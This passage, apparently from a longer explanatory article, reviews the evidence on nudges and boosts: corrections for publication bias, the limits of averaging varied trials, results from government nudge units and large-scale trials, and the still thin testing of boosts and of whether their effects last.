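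Maier and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this in a letter, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. According to The Behavioral Scientist, the correction lowered estimates such as 0.48 to figures such as 0.01, and Maier and colleagues concluded that "no evidence remains that nudges are effective as tools for behaviour change." Some types of nudge still had an effect after the correction. Another letter, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022), argued that the average was too high and that the results varied too much for an average to represent them well.

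A single average is a poor guide, however it is corrected. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, looked at several of the combined studies and argued that averaging such different things is meaningless. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes the same objection to the critics, because they replaced one number with another. Hundreds of nudges with different methods, aims and audiences can't all have the same effect, so an average near zero can include some that work well and others that do harm.

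Large trials give a better idea of what a government can expect. Researchers found that nudges had much smaller effects in trials by government nudge units than in trials published in academic journals. Publication bias, made worse by small samples, could explain the whole gap. The types of nudge also differed, since a government is more likely to send a letter than to have someone talk to people in person. Most people asked to predict the units' results expected larger effects than the trials found, but people who designed nudges for a living were almost exactly right.

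In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied 123 nudge trials with more than 20 million people and named two further reasons why effects vary. These are people's initial motivation and substitution, where a nudge changes how people do something instead of whether they do it. For example, a text message with a booking link may fill a clinic's online calendar with patients who would otherwise have phoned. A trial that counted only online bookings would exaggerate the benefit.

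Small effects can still be worth having. A letter that cuts electricity use by 1% costs very little, and an energy company can send it to millions of homes. But the corrections weaken the common argument that nudging produces large changes for almost no money.

### Have boosts faced the same scrutiny?

Critics have examined nudges more closely than boosts, partly because nudges have been tested in more trials. When the dormitory researchers published their results in 2023, they knew of no review of energy-saving boosts comparable to those of nudges. Most existing reviews of boosts cover a single kind, such as natural frequencies or training against biases.

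Boost research has the features that caused trouble for nudges. Many trials are small, and much of the work comes from people who favour the approach and can choose among several measures of success. The dormitory trial, for example, measured electricity and warm water consumption, use of the tips, competence and confidence, and the boost did well on only some of them. The researchers reported the failures too, but a less careful team could have published only the successes.

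Reassuringly, the hospital researchers, the savings trial team and, for their Serbian sample, Franklin and colleagues registered their plans in advance. Disappointing results also get published, including those from Bradt's survey and the phone lessons for shopkeepers in India and the Philippines. But nobody knows how many unsuccessful boosts remain unpublished.

The broadest review so far, by Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues including Hertwig, combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts, based on 6,327 randomised trials with more than nine million people. Before correction for publication bias, the average effect was 0.17, well below the 0.43 reported for nudges, and the results varied widely. In 2026, other researchers looked at behavioural measures, excluding financial incentives, meant to reduce households' effect on the climate. They concluded that the average benefit in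 earlier reports may largely reflect publication bias, although some individual measures might work.

The claim that boosts last longer than nudges has had the least testing. To check it, researchers would have to end both interventions, wait, and then measure people's skill as well as their behaviour. In the dormitories, researchers measured skill but kept sending the tips. In the gambling trials, they made sure people had learned the skill but tested them at once. Only the hospital team followed up after ending the interventions, but they waited just one week and didn't test what the nurses had learned.
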